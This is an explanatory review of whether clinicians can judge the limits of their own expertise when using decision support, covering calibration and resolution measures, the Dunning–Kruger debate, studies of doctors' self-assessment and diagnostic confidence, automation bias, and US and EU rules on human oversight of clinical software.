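# Can clinicians judge the limits of their own expertise when using decision support?

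## What does it mean for a clinician to know the limits of their expertise?

Decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. It includes alerts about drug interactions, scores that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or stroke, programs that read X-rays and photographs of skin, and language models that answer doctors' questions. Nearly all of it lets the clinician decide whether to consult it, whether to follow it and when to overrule it. This arrangement depends on clinicians being able to tell the cases they handle well from those they handle badly. Psychologists study this ability as metacognition, which means reasoning about one's own thinking and knowledge, and they have mostly studied it in people who work without software.

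Suppose a general practitioner (GP) examines a brown, slightly uneven patch on a patient's calf and takes it for a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth common in later life. She photographs it, and her software labels the image a suspected melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. She can reassure the patient, refer him to a dermatologist, or look again with the software's suggestion in mind. Whichever she does, she relies on three judgements that are easy to confuse.

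A self-assessment is a person's overall view of how competent they are in some field, such as "I am good at this kind of problem." The GP bases hers on her training, the courses she has taken and the skin complaints she remembers treating, not on the man with the patch on his calf.

A clinician who thinks "I am right about this patient" is self-monitoring, which means sensing from moment to moment during a task whether they are getting it right. Self-monitoring can differ from self-assessment in either direction. A GP who rates herself poor at diagnosing skin conditions may see a textbook keratosis, name it correctly and have good reason to feel sure. A dermatologist who rightly rates himself highly may miss a melanoma that lacks pigment without feeling any doubt.

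To judge whether she is more likely to be right than the tool, a clinician needs to know the tool's accuracy as well as her own. Suppose a GP correctly classifies 80 of every 100 lesions of a given kind as harmless or cancerous, and the software correctly classifies 90. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and over many disagreements it will more often be the software. A GP who knows her own accuracy perfectly can still choose badly if she doesn't know the software's. She can also have good reason to doubt herself and still do worse by following the software. If she gets 60 in 100 right on dark skin, and the software gets only 55 because its developers trained it mostly on pale skin, she should probably ignore its advice.

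Having a doubt is also different from acting on it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023), a review of the psychology of self-assessment, uses the psychologists Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging one's own knowledge, and control is acting on that judgement by treating the patient, looking something up or referring. The review describes a test of the link between the two by Koriat and Goldsmith. Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions and could withhold any answer. They lost money for wrong answers but not for withheld ones. The experimenters then made them answer every question. The volunteers were much more likely to be wrong on the questions they had skipped, so in that setting they could tell, to a useful degree, which answers they did not know.

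A surgery is a harder setting because passing has drawbacks there. Fraundorf and colleagues report that people seek help more often when they feel less sure, but sometimes don't seek it even when their confidence is low. They attribute this to the time asking takes and the possible loss of standing with colleagues or supervisors. A GP with a full waiting room might recognise the limits of her expertise and still not refer a patient.

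### Calibration and resolution

To test a clinician's self-monitoring, researchers need a measure of confidence that they can compare with how often the clinician is right. Many studies in medicine ask doctors whether they feel "somewhat" or "very" confident. Fraundorf and colleagues point out that such answers cannot reveal overconfidence, because nobody has defined how often a "somewhat confident" doctor should be right. Confidence stated as a percentage can be checked against accuracy, and it can be judged in two separate ways.

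Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a clinician is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers she gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Resolution, also called discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A doctor with good resolution is more confident on the cases she gets right than on those she gets wrong, even if her stated confidence is too high or too low overall.

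The simplest measure of miscalibration is a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A doctor whose confidence averages 85% and who is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. This measure can miss large errors, because overconfidence in some cases cancels out underconfidence in others. For example, a doctor might be 100% confident in half of her cases, 40% confident in the other half, and right 70% of the time in both. Her overconfidence by this measure is zero, although her confidence is 30 points too high in the first half and 30 points too low in the second.

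The Brier score avoids the cancelling. For each case, take the stated confidence as a fraction, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result; the score is the average over all cases, and zero is perfect. It breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation starts by sorting the answers into groups by stated confidence. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's accuracy and the person's overall accuracy, averaged in the same way, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it depends only on how often the person is right.

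Two imaginary doctors show why the parts matter more than the total. Each sees 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. Dr Ahmed says he is 70% confident every time. Dr Berg says he is 95% confident when he is right and 85% confident when he is wrong.

| | Dr Ahmed | Dr Berg |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 70% | 92% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 22 points |
| Reliability (calibration error) | 0 | 0.2185 |
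| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2185 |

Dr Ahmed is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide when to ask for help. If a colleague offered to review 30 of her cases, she would have to choose them at random, and they would include an average of nine of her 30 mistakes. Dr Berg is grossly overconfident, but he could hand over the 30 cases in which he was 85% confident, and these would include all his mistakes. Dr Ahmed still has a slightly better Brier score.

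Dr Berg's fault is also easier to fix. A colleague who kept a record of his answers could tell him to treat any 85% as a warning, which would solve the problem. No such advice would help Dr Ahmed, because a number that never changes can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

Nobody's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as perfectly as Dr Berg's. With ratings like his, he could get every yes-or-no question right by reversing each answer he rated at 85%. If he instead said "95%" in 60 of his right cases and 10 of his wrong ones, and "85%" in the remaining 10 right and 20 wrong, his resolution would drop from 0.21 to about 0.06. Asking for help at 85% would still catch 20 of his 30 mistakes, compared with nine for Dr Ahmed.

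Resolution also has a weakness as a measure of self-knowledge, because it tends to rise with skill. A doctor who easily tells melanomas from harmless lesions has strong evidence in most cases, so her confidence will separate her right answers from her wrong ones better than a beginner's, even if she has no more insight into herself. Psychologists correct for this with a ratio, meta-d′/d′ (read "meta-d-prime over d-prime"). The lower term, d′, measures how well a person's answers tell two kinds of case apart. The upper term, meta-d′, is calculated from the person's confidence ratings by comparing them with those of an ideal judge, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answers. It is the d′ that the ideal judge would need for confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the person's does. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence uses all the evidence behind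 the answers. At 0.5, it is only as informative as that of an ideal judge with half the person's skill. At 0, which is Dr Ahmed's score, it does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

Measured values look like a blend of the two imaginary doctors' values. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint on 300 novices rather than clinicians, volunteers judged the probability that a white blood cell in a photograph was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Before they saw any AI output, they classified about 70% of the cells correctly, much like the imaginary doctors, but almost half of their probabilities were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. Their calibration error was about 0.065, and their resolution was between 0.05 and 0.06, out of a perfect 0.25. One group then practised with an AI model that displayed cautious probabilities. Its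 calibration error fell by about a third, but the data did not show that its resolution improved more than the other groups' did. So calibration and resolution can vary separately in real people too.

Researchers disagree about which of the two a doctor needs more. As Fraundorf and colleagues tell it, one side holds that the trouble with physicians is overconfidence, and that they have little chance to unlearn it: the patient with the wrong diagnosis recovers anyway, or goes to another hospital, or dies, and the doctor never hears of the mistake. Eva and Regehr, who study medical education, answer that doctors seldom have to estimate their overall hit rate. What they need is to recognise the particular case in which to slow down, and that is closer to resolution. Fraundorf and colleagues think that both are probably valuable and that hardly anyone has compared them directly. (The reviews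 they cite find that physicians' self-assessments predict their performance, but only weakly to moderately.)

Decision support strengthens the case for calibration. Eva and Regehr seem right about a doctor working alone, who only has to choose which cases deserve a second look and can do that with a ranking. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a tool over their own judgement also needs to know how likely they are to be right. Suppose both imaginary doctors have a tool that is right in 80% of such cases, and each trusts whichever percentage is higher. Dr Ahmed always follows the tool. Dr Berg is excellent at sensing which of his judgements are more doubtful, but his confidence never falls below 85%, so he never follows the tool, even in the 30 cases where he is wrong.

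### What can go wrong between clinician and tool

Different kinds of decision support require clinicians to judge the limits of their expertise at different moments. A drug alert appears automatically when a doctor prescribes, and she then decides whether to follow or override it. With a risk score, she decides how much weight to give the number relative to what she sees at the bedside. Image-reading software answers the same question she is trying to answer, often at the same time. With a language model, she usually has to decide whether to ask, so she must judge whether she needs help before she sees any advice, and if she feels sure but is wrong, she may never ask.

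Clinicians over-rely on a tool when they follow wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice in favour of their own wrong answer. For example, software might advise a GP to refer a patient with a patch on his calf as a suspected cancer case. If the patch is a keratosis and she refers him because of the advice, she has over-relied; if it is a melanoma and she sends him home, she has under-relied. Counting how often doctors accept advice doesn't measure either error, because a doctor who accepts 95% of a tool's suggestions may be right to do so if the 5% she rejects are the wrong ones.

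Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision support (FDA, 2026) divides the resulting errors into commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. A related problem is complacency. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems are highly reliable, and so may miss the rare mistake. Overreliance also has causes other than automation bias. A GP may study an image carefully, find no reason to doubt the software's incorrect label, and follow it. Being more vigilant would not help her, because she had no means of detecting the error.

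Designers have remedies for some of these problems. Friction is any step added to make accepting advice slower or harder, such as a second click or a box for typing a reason. A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that aims to make a person reason deliberately, such as a checklist or an enforced pause. In a commit-first design, the clinician records an answer before seeing the advice. The GP would enter "keratosis, 70% sure" before seeing the software's answer, "melanoma". Such entries would also build up the kind of record that Dr Berg's colleague needed. Another remedy is deferral, which sends a case to the person or system more likely to get it right. The clinician can defer to the software, or the software can return an image that it classifies poorly to the clinician.

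### What the rules take for granted

Current rules in the United States and the European Union treat the clinician's judgement as a safeguard without testing it. American law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, the last being that a clinician can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how it performed in validation studies. Out of concern about automation bias, the agency excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be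 able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Both texts cover the software's limits thoroughly, but neither requires anyone to check whether clinicians can tell when they are more likely than the software to be right. Whether an override improves a decision depends on that judgement. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for a diagnosis. AHRQ is more doubtful than either text. It describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

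The GP's skin software would not get the American exemption, because the FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images and treats software that analyses medical images for diagnosis as a device, however well it explains its results. A program that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a clinician to review and finalise, can avoid device requirements. The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, replaced a version issued on 6 January. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that the earlier version lets more products reach the market without prior FDA review. The safe use of those products depends more on the clinician's own review.

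The rule for European doctors will take effect later. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most medical devices containing AI are automatically high-risk under the AI Act because an outside body must assess them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products such as these from 2 August 2028, and to the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027. The legal route may change before then. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted by 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that the AI Act and the medical-device rules both impose on such devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee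 still wants medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in the session of 14–17 December, before negotiations with the member states.

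## How do clinicians judge their own competence in general?

Clinicians have to infer how good they are from signs that usually go with knowing something. Fraundorf and colleagues report that cognitive psychologists have largely given up the idea that people can inspect the strength of their own knowledge. A GP judging how good she is at skin complaints may consider how much she can recall about them, how familiar the material feels, how fast she tends to recognise what she sees, her years in practice and the mistakes she has heard about. All of these signs are of some use, but any of them can mislead her.

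### What people go by

How much people can recall about a subject strongly predicts how confident they feel, whether or not what they recall is correct. Usually this does no harm, because people recall more about subjects they know well. But a GP who remembers a lot about a treatment that specialists have since abandoned will feel just as well informed as one who has kept up.

Material can feel familiar for reasons unrelated to how well people know it. Fraundorf and colleagues review experiments in which people expected to remember words better when they were printed larger or played louder, though neither affected memory. In another experiment, people felt they would retain more from web pages that loaded faster. Several studies have also found that people who look something up then believe they already knew it, although one attempt to replicate this failed. That error may be fairly harmless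 for a doctor, as long as she will have the same reference available when she sees the patient.

The right diagnosis often occurs to a doctor almost at once, so speed is a reasonable sign that a diagnosis is correct. But a wrong diagnosis can occur to her just as quickly, and she then can't tell from the experience that it is wrong.

Years in practice gradually become a misleading guide to competence, because people underestimate how much they will forget. In experiments, people asked to predict their memory a year ahead gave much the same estimates as those asked about the following week. A doctor who qualified twenty years ago may therefore still be rating the knowledge she had then. A professional title has the same weakness and is also too broad. Being a dermatologist is good evidence of competence with eczema, but weaker evidence of competence with a tumour the dermatologist has seen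 twice.

Experience would correct doctors' misjudgments of their own competence if they heard about more of their mistakes. Suppose a GP makes 1,000 skin diagnoses, gets 100 wrong and learns of ten. She would believe she was right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Seeing another 1,000 patients with the same feedback would make her more confident in the 99% estimate without correcting it.

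Warning people about these traps helps only to a limited extent. Fraundorf and colleagues cite experiments in which people knew that a feeling of ease could mislead them and were told to disregard it, but it still influenced their judgments.

### How doctors' self-ratings compare with tests

The usual reference on how accurately doctors judge their own competence is a systematic review by Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*. They looked for studies in which doctors rated their own knowledge or skill and somebody else then measured it, using an examination, an actor playing a patient, a check of medical records or supervisors' ratings. Out of 725 articles, 17 met their criteria. Three of those used two outside measures each, giving 20 comparisons in total. Doctors who rated themselves higher also did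 better in seven of the comparisons, while the other 13 showed little relation, none, or an inverse one.

The inverse result came from 93 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who injected a simulated knee. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do (a correlation of −0.25). A study of 67 New Zealand GPs is more typical of the 13. The GPs' ratings of their knowledge of diabetes, thyroid disease and sexually transmitted disease correlated at about 0.2 with their scores on true-or-false tests. If both measures follow a bell curve, the GP with the higher self-rating in a randomly chosen pair would also have the higher test score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An older meta-analysis that Davis and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.39 across students in several professions, which corresponds to 63%.

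Doctors can also be unaware of a whole area of weakness. Researchers asked 17 British GPs with extra training in children's palliative care what they needed to learn, then read diaries in which the GPs had noted needs that arose at work. The GPs had named their biomedical gaps but missed eight of the 11 most important needs, which concerned things like ethics, communication and coping.

The positive results mostly come from situations where supervisors had watched the trainees over time and could have told them how they were doing, or where the skill was narrow and specialised. For example, American paediatricians and gynaecologists who called themselves skilled at recognising sexual abuse in children agreed, as a group, with a panel of experts on how to interpret all seven test cases, while the less skilled group agreed on five. But up to 20% of the self-described experts disagreed with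 the panel.

The count of seven is probably too high. It includes a study of 55 Canadian primary care doctors in which, according to the review itself, those who thought themselves more sensitive to patients' hidden emotions were *less* accurate at diagnosing depression and anxiety. Reclassifying that study changes the tally to 14 to six.

Seniority gave no consistent advantage, though few of the studies looked at age or experience. Neither age nor experience made the injectors better judges of their own injections. Older doctors were less inclined to diagnose emotional problems, but in a study of smallpox the older or more experienced doctors did better. The proportion of poor results was no lower among practising doctors than among trainees.

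The 17 studies that Davis and colleagues reviewed have several weaknesses. One had only 12 participants, most did not blind the outside assessment to the doctors' self-ratings, and Davis and colleagues found flawed statistics in several. They did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things. Even better studies of this kind could show only whether doctors who think they are better than their colleagues really are. A correlation cannot show whether doctors as a group rate themselves too highly, because it would still be perfect if they all overrated themselves by the same amount. The review is good evidence that a doctor's self-assessment is a weak guide to her standing among other doctors, but it supports little beyond that.

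Reviews also disagree about which skills people misjudge most. Fraundorf and colleagues cite one that found self-assessment less accurate for clinical performance than for factual knowledge. *Enhancing nursing and other healthcare professionals' knowledge of childhood sexual abuse* (Adisa, Tyrrell and Allen, 2025) summarises another, which found practical skills easier to judge than knowledge. That review also found that learners judge their peers more accurately than themselves.

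### Are the least skilled the least aware?

Davis and colleagues were most troubled that the weakest performers judged themselves least accurately. Family medicine residents in the bottom quarter of an examination were worse than the rest at recognising what they needed to learn, and newly qualified British doctors judged themselves less accurately on the skills they performed badly. This looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the people with the least skill at something overestimate themselves the most.

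The Dunning–Kruger effect takes its name from Kruger and Dunning (1999), who tested Cornell students on humour, logic and grammar in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. On the logic test, 45 students answered 20 questions and then guessed their scores. The bottom quarter averaged 9.6 right answers and thought they had 14.2. The top quarter averaged 16.9 and thought they had 14.0, so the weakest students guessed slightly higher scores than the strongest. Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people carry a dual burden, because the knowledge needed to get an answer right is often the same knowledge needed to recognise a wrong one. A GP who misdiagnoses a patch of skin because she has learned the wrong criteria for melanoma will not find the error by checking her diagnosis against those same criteria.

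The explanation is plausible, but the graph that made it famous is weak evidence for it. That graph sorts people into quarters by test score and plots how highly each quarter ranked itself. In PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong*, one of the researchers describes a simulation that produced much the same graph from random numbers. They gave each of 1,154 imaginary people a random test score and a random self-rating, so every quarter rated itself, on average, at the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter actually averaged about the 12th percentile, so it seemed to overestimate itself by nearly 40 points, and the top quarter seemed to underestimate itself by as much, even though low scorers had no less insight than high scorers.

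Kruger and Dunning saw this objection coming. If it were the whole story, they replied, the top quarter would be as far out as the bottom, and in their data it was much closer. But most people also rate themselves above average, and that is enough to produce the lopsidedness. On the logic test, students put their scores at the 61st percentile on average. Here is what they said, next to what they would have said if everyone had guessed blindly around that figure:

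| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| True percentile | 12 | 86 |
| Students' own estimate | 62 | 68 |
| Error in their estimate | +50 | −18 |
| Blind guess around 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Error in the blind guess | +49 | −25 |

The bottom quarter's error is almost exactly what blind guessing gives. (On this test, the correlations between the students' estimates and their scores were too small to distinguish from zero.)

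Luck can also make low scorers appear to overestimate themselves. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their view of themselves doesn't drop along with that one score. Researchers can remove this effect, called regression to the mean, by ranking people on a different test from the one they are judging. A reply in The Psychologist argues that the overestimation is real, citing a study in which it shrank somewhat but remained when students were ranked by their grades in earlier courses. Luck on the day therefore can't explain all of the overestimation, but it could still arise if everyone guesses vaguely and a little optimistically, because such a guess is furthest from the truth for those at the bottom.

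A study testing the dual burden has to look for something that vague optimism alone would not produce. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, propose two such signs. If less able people have less insight, their self-ratings should be scattered more widely around the general trend, and the line relating self-rating to ability should curve. They found neither sign in 929 members of the public who estimated their own intelligence and took a test of it. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that the way they recoded the self-ratings probably accounts for the missing scatter, which makes the null result less secure.

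Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, did find a difference in insight. They modelled a sensible person who starts a test with some belief about her ability and updates it as she judges each of her answers right or wrong. If everyone misjudges the same fraction of their answers, low scorers still overestimate themselves, because their prior belief pulls the estimate up. But if low scorers misjudge more of their answers, the curve relating estimated to real scores flattens at the low end. Someone who can only guess whether each answer is right learns nothing about her ability from taking the test. Jansen and colleagues then repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people each, and the version of the model in which low scorers misjudge more answers fitted the data better. This result deserves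 more weight than the null result, since each study had over four times as many participants, who judged their performance on a test they had just taken rather than their general intelligence.

However, low scorers may overestimate themselves mainly because their scores are low, rather than because they have poor insight. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 students and graduates 48 visual puzzles to establish their skill, then another 90 with a confidence rating after each. Poor performers' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well, but their metacognitive efficiency (the meta-d′/d′ ratio, which adjusts for skill) was no lower than anyone else's. They were also less confident than the good performers, as they should have been. Differences in insight explained almost none of the overestimation, which came overwhelmingly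 from the low scores themselves.

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Jansen and colleagues' model doesn't separate insight from skill, so it can't show whether low scorers are bad at weighing the evidence behind their answers or have little evidence to weigh. McIntosh and colleagues' data support the second explanation. This leaves a fairly modest version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are poor at a task get weaker signals about which of their answers are wrong. The idea that incompetent people are unusually sure of themselves doesn't hold, at least on these puzzles. None of these experiments tested clinicians, but if the result carries over, a GP's doubts will be least informative in the fields she knows least, however humble she is about them.

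### Is overall self-assessment the wrong target?

If Eva and Regehr are right that doctors mainly need to recognise when to slow down, poor overall self-assessment matters much less. The GP can be quite wrong about how she ranks at dermatology, provided she slows down when a particular patch of skin calls for it.

Kruger and Dunning's grammar test gives this some support, though they ran it for another purpose. Students' ratings of their general grammar ability correlated at only 0.14 with their test scores. The same students' guesses at how many questions they had just got right correlated at 0.54 with those scores. If we compared two students at random, picking the one with the higher ability rating would identify the higher scorer 54% of the time, and picking the one with the higher guess would do so 68% of the time.

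Eva and Regehr ran experiments in which people could skip questions. Fraundorf and colleagues report that learners tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. Eva and Regehr also measured how long people took to decide whether to answer, reasoning that hesitation is a sign of self-monitoring that can be measured without a rating scale. The time people took was related to how well they did. So people can judge their overall ability inaccurately and still sense fairly well which questions are beyond them.

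It is less clear that this is enough for safety. Imagine someone who skips 20 of 100 questions, 15 of which she would have got wrong, and then gets 15 of the other 80 wrong. She chose well what to skip, since she was four times as likely to be wrong on those questions as on the ones she answered. Yet she still made half of the 30 errors she would have made by answering everything. In a clinic, those 15 errors would be patients for whom she never asked anyone's advice.

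Cleary, Konopasky and colleagues (2019), in *First-year medical students' calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities*, note that Eva and Regehr found self-assessment less accurate in open-ended clinical encounters than in narrow written tests. Their own study found large errors even when students judged a single task they had just completed. They had 157 students question and examine a simulated patient with iron-deficiency anaemia, then estimate what share of their questions an expert would call essential. The students' average estimate was 63%, but the true figure was 17%. For the physical examination, they estimated 70%, and the true figure was 34%. Nearly all of them overestimated themselves on both, though they correctly sensed that the questioning had gone worse. Because the students had no previous training in clinical reasoning and could hardly have known what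 an expert would consider essential, we can infer little about experienced doctors from the size of the error.

The best-known evidence on experienced practitioners comes from the surgeon Carol-anne Moulton, who with Regehr and others interviewed surgeons about slowing down at the right moment. The surgeons described shifting from routine, almost automatic operating to deliberate attention. Sometimes they planned the shift before the operation because they knew which step would be difficult, and sometimes they reacted to something unexpected. Recognizing when to slow down is much closer to the skill that decision support requires than answering a general-knowledge quiz is. The interviews suggest that experts notice the limits of their competence at least some of the time, and that noticing them changes what they do.

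Interviews can't show how often clinicians fail to notice that they should slow down. A surgeon can describe the times he slowed down, and perhaps the times he didn't and the patient was harmed. But if he carried on when he should have stopped and no harm followed, he has nothing to report. Quizzes have a related limitation, because everyone taking one knows there is a question to answer, whereas a GP may see nothing in a patient that calls for a second thought. Fraundorf and colleagues describe hard questions on which the most common answer is wrong, and people who feel surer of their answers to these questions are *more* likely to be mistaken. To find out how many of a clinician's cases are like that, researchers need patients whose true diagnosis they know and a record of how sure the clinician was about each.

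## Does a clinician's confidence in a case show whether they are right?

Researchers usually measure confidence and accuracy using vignettes, short accounts of invented patients whose diagnoses are settled in advance. They ask clinicians what is wrong with the patient and how sure they are. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 44 of which used written vignettes. Only 33 of the 77 analysed calibration, meaning how well confidence matched accuracy, and these often found a mismatch. Some groups of clinicians were overconfident, while others were underconfident.

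Individual studies can seem to contradict one another, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked and which cases they chose. In one study, doctors doubted correct diagnoses more often than they trusted wrong ones. In another, they were nearly as confident about cases that almost everyone got wrong as about much easier ones. A recent French study found both overconfidence and what the researchers call "relatively good insight".

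### Wanting help with a hard case

In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) wanted to know whether decision support should give advice unprompted or only when a doctor requests it. They wrote up 36 difficult cases in internal medicine and gave nine to each of 216 participants: 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. The write-ups often left out the biopsy or scan that would have led directly to the diagnosis. After each diagnosis, participants rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to ask for further help with the case, and the researchers used this rating as their measure of confidence.

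The faculty were right in 50% of cases and the residents in 44%, according to Today’s Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), a magazine report that includes an interview with Friedman. Confidence matched correctness if a participant was right and wanted no help, or was wrong and wanted it. That happened in 64% of the faculty's cases and 63% of the residents'. At those rates, 100 cases would divide roughly like this:

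| | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wanted no help | 22 | 27 |
| Right, wanted help | 22 | 23 |
| Wrong, wanted help | 41 | 37 |
| Wrong, wanted no help | 15 | 13 |

Faculty were right about 68% of the time when they wanted no help and 38% when they wanted it. For residents, the figures were 59% and 35%. Both groups were therefore right more often when they were confident, but about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses came from doctors who wanted no help.

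The students scored highest on this measure, at 78%, mostly because the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. The three groups together were right 40% of the time, so the students must have been right about 26% of the time. A student who asked for help with every case would have scored about 74%, even with no sense of which answers were right.

Friedman concluded that "we can't count on physicians to know when they're right and when they're wrong." He thought it was poor design for software to always wait for a doctor to ask for advice, though he also didn't want to overwhelm doctors with advice they didn't need. In the table, the faculty would have asked such software about 37 of their 50 wrong diagnoses, giving it a chance to correct them. They would also have asked about 23 diagnoses that were already right, and Friedman warned that advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct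 diagnosis. Offering advice unasked might not correct the other 13 mistakes, because doctors who wrongly feel sure may be unreceptive to it.

### Confidence on easier and harder cases

Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues (2013) compared doctors' confidence on easier and harder cases. They gave 118 American general internists four vignettes, two of each kind. Each vignette had four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the test that settled the diagnosis. After every stage, the doctors listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the final test, they also said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or something to read.

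*Bold and Wrong*, a CRICO podcast in which Meyer and Singh discuss the study, describes an easier case and a harder one. In the easier case, a 60-year-old man had three weeks of cramping pain in his lower abdomen, with anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. In the harder case, a 68-year-old man had a fever, fatigue, aching joints and painful shoulders, but no swelling.

The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Their confidence therefore hardly followed their accuracy, although ratings like these can't show exactly how overconfident the doctors were.

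The harder cases may not have felt hard. A doctor who thinks of a common illness that explains a fever and sore shoulders may see no reason to keep looking. The harder vignettes would then resemble the quiz questions on which the most common answer is wrong and more confident people are more likely to be wrong. There were only two harder vignettes, so the result depends heavily on which two the researchers picked.

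A study with more cases found a milder version of the same pattern. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants assessed seven cases. About 70% were right about the best-recognised lesion and 35% about the worst-recognised, while participants' average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 for the first and 6.3 for the second. They were slightly less confident about another lesion than about the worst-recognised one, although 54% got it right.

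### Sixty patients with headaches

*Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025, preprint) used far more cases and a confidence scale that could be compared directly with accuracy. Online, 52 French doctors (19 GPs, 18 emergency physicians and 15 neurologists) read 60 vignettes about patients with an acute headache not caused by injury, and decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half of the vignettes contained at least one red flag, a feature that guidelines treat as a reason for urgency, such as a sudden onset, a stiff neck, a fever or pregnancy.

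The doctors marked their confidence on a line that ran from choosing at random to being certain. The researchers recorded the random end as 50%, because a guess between two answers is right half the time, and the certain end as 100%.

On average, the doctors were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident, so they were overconfident by about 9 points. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. Doctors with higher average confidence were no more accurate than the others. However, the doctors differed little in skill, which would make any link between confidence and accuracy hard to detect. Half of them scored between 75% and 83%, and on a 60-question test luck alone can make scores differ by several points.

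Each doctor's confidence was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with a median gap of 4 points. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was about 0.60, so the doctors' confidence was as informative as that of an ideal judge with three-fifths of their skill. If neither leaned towards one answer, such a judge would get about 70% of these cases right, and the doctors would get about 81%.

Lakhlifi and colleagues call this reasonable insight and note that the ratio is in line with those found in perception experiments. It is less reassuring if doctors must use their confidence to decide which patients to ask about. A doctor who feels 88% sure when she is right and 84% sure when she is wrong would have to notice a four-point difference in her confidence, which she has never had to express as a number.

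Doctors were also more confident when they made the more dangerous kind of mistake. They were 84.2% sure on average when they missed an urgent case, compared with 81.7% when they called for an urgent investigation that the patient didn't need.

The doctors were least accurate on vignettes with a single red flag, where median accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 86.5% for vignettes with no red flag and 87.5% for those with two or more. Their confidence was not detectably lower on the single-flag vignettes. A doctor who overlooks the only red flag, or decides that it doesn't matter, has no other red flag to make her doubt her answer.

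In this study, an answer was "right" if it matched the guidelines, because there were no real patients whose later scans could show who was correct. A sensible doctor might most easily disagree with a guideline when there is a single red flag, and in one vignette only 14 of the 52 doctors gave the guideline's answer. Some of the apparent overconfidence could therefore be reasonable disagreement, but probably not much, because the results were nearly identical when the researchers counted the majority's answer as correct instead.

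The study also found that less accurate doctors tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and overconfidence. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a low accuracy score automatically raises it, which can produce a pattern that looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect. Given how widely confidence and overconfidence varied between these doctors, the correlation would have been about −0.70 even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy.

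### Why the results differ

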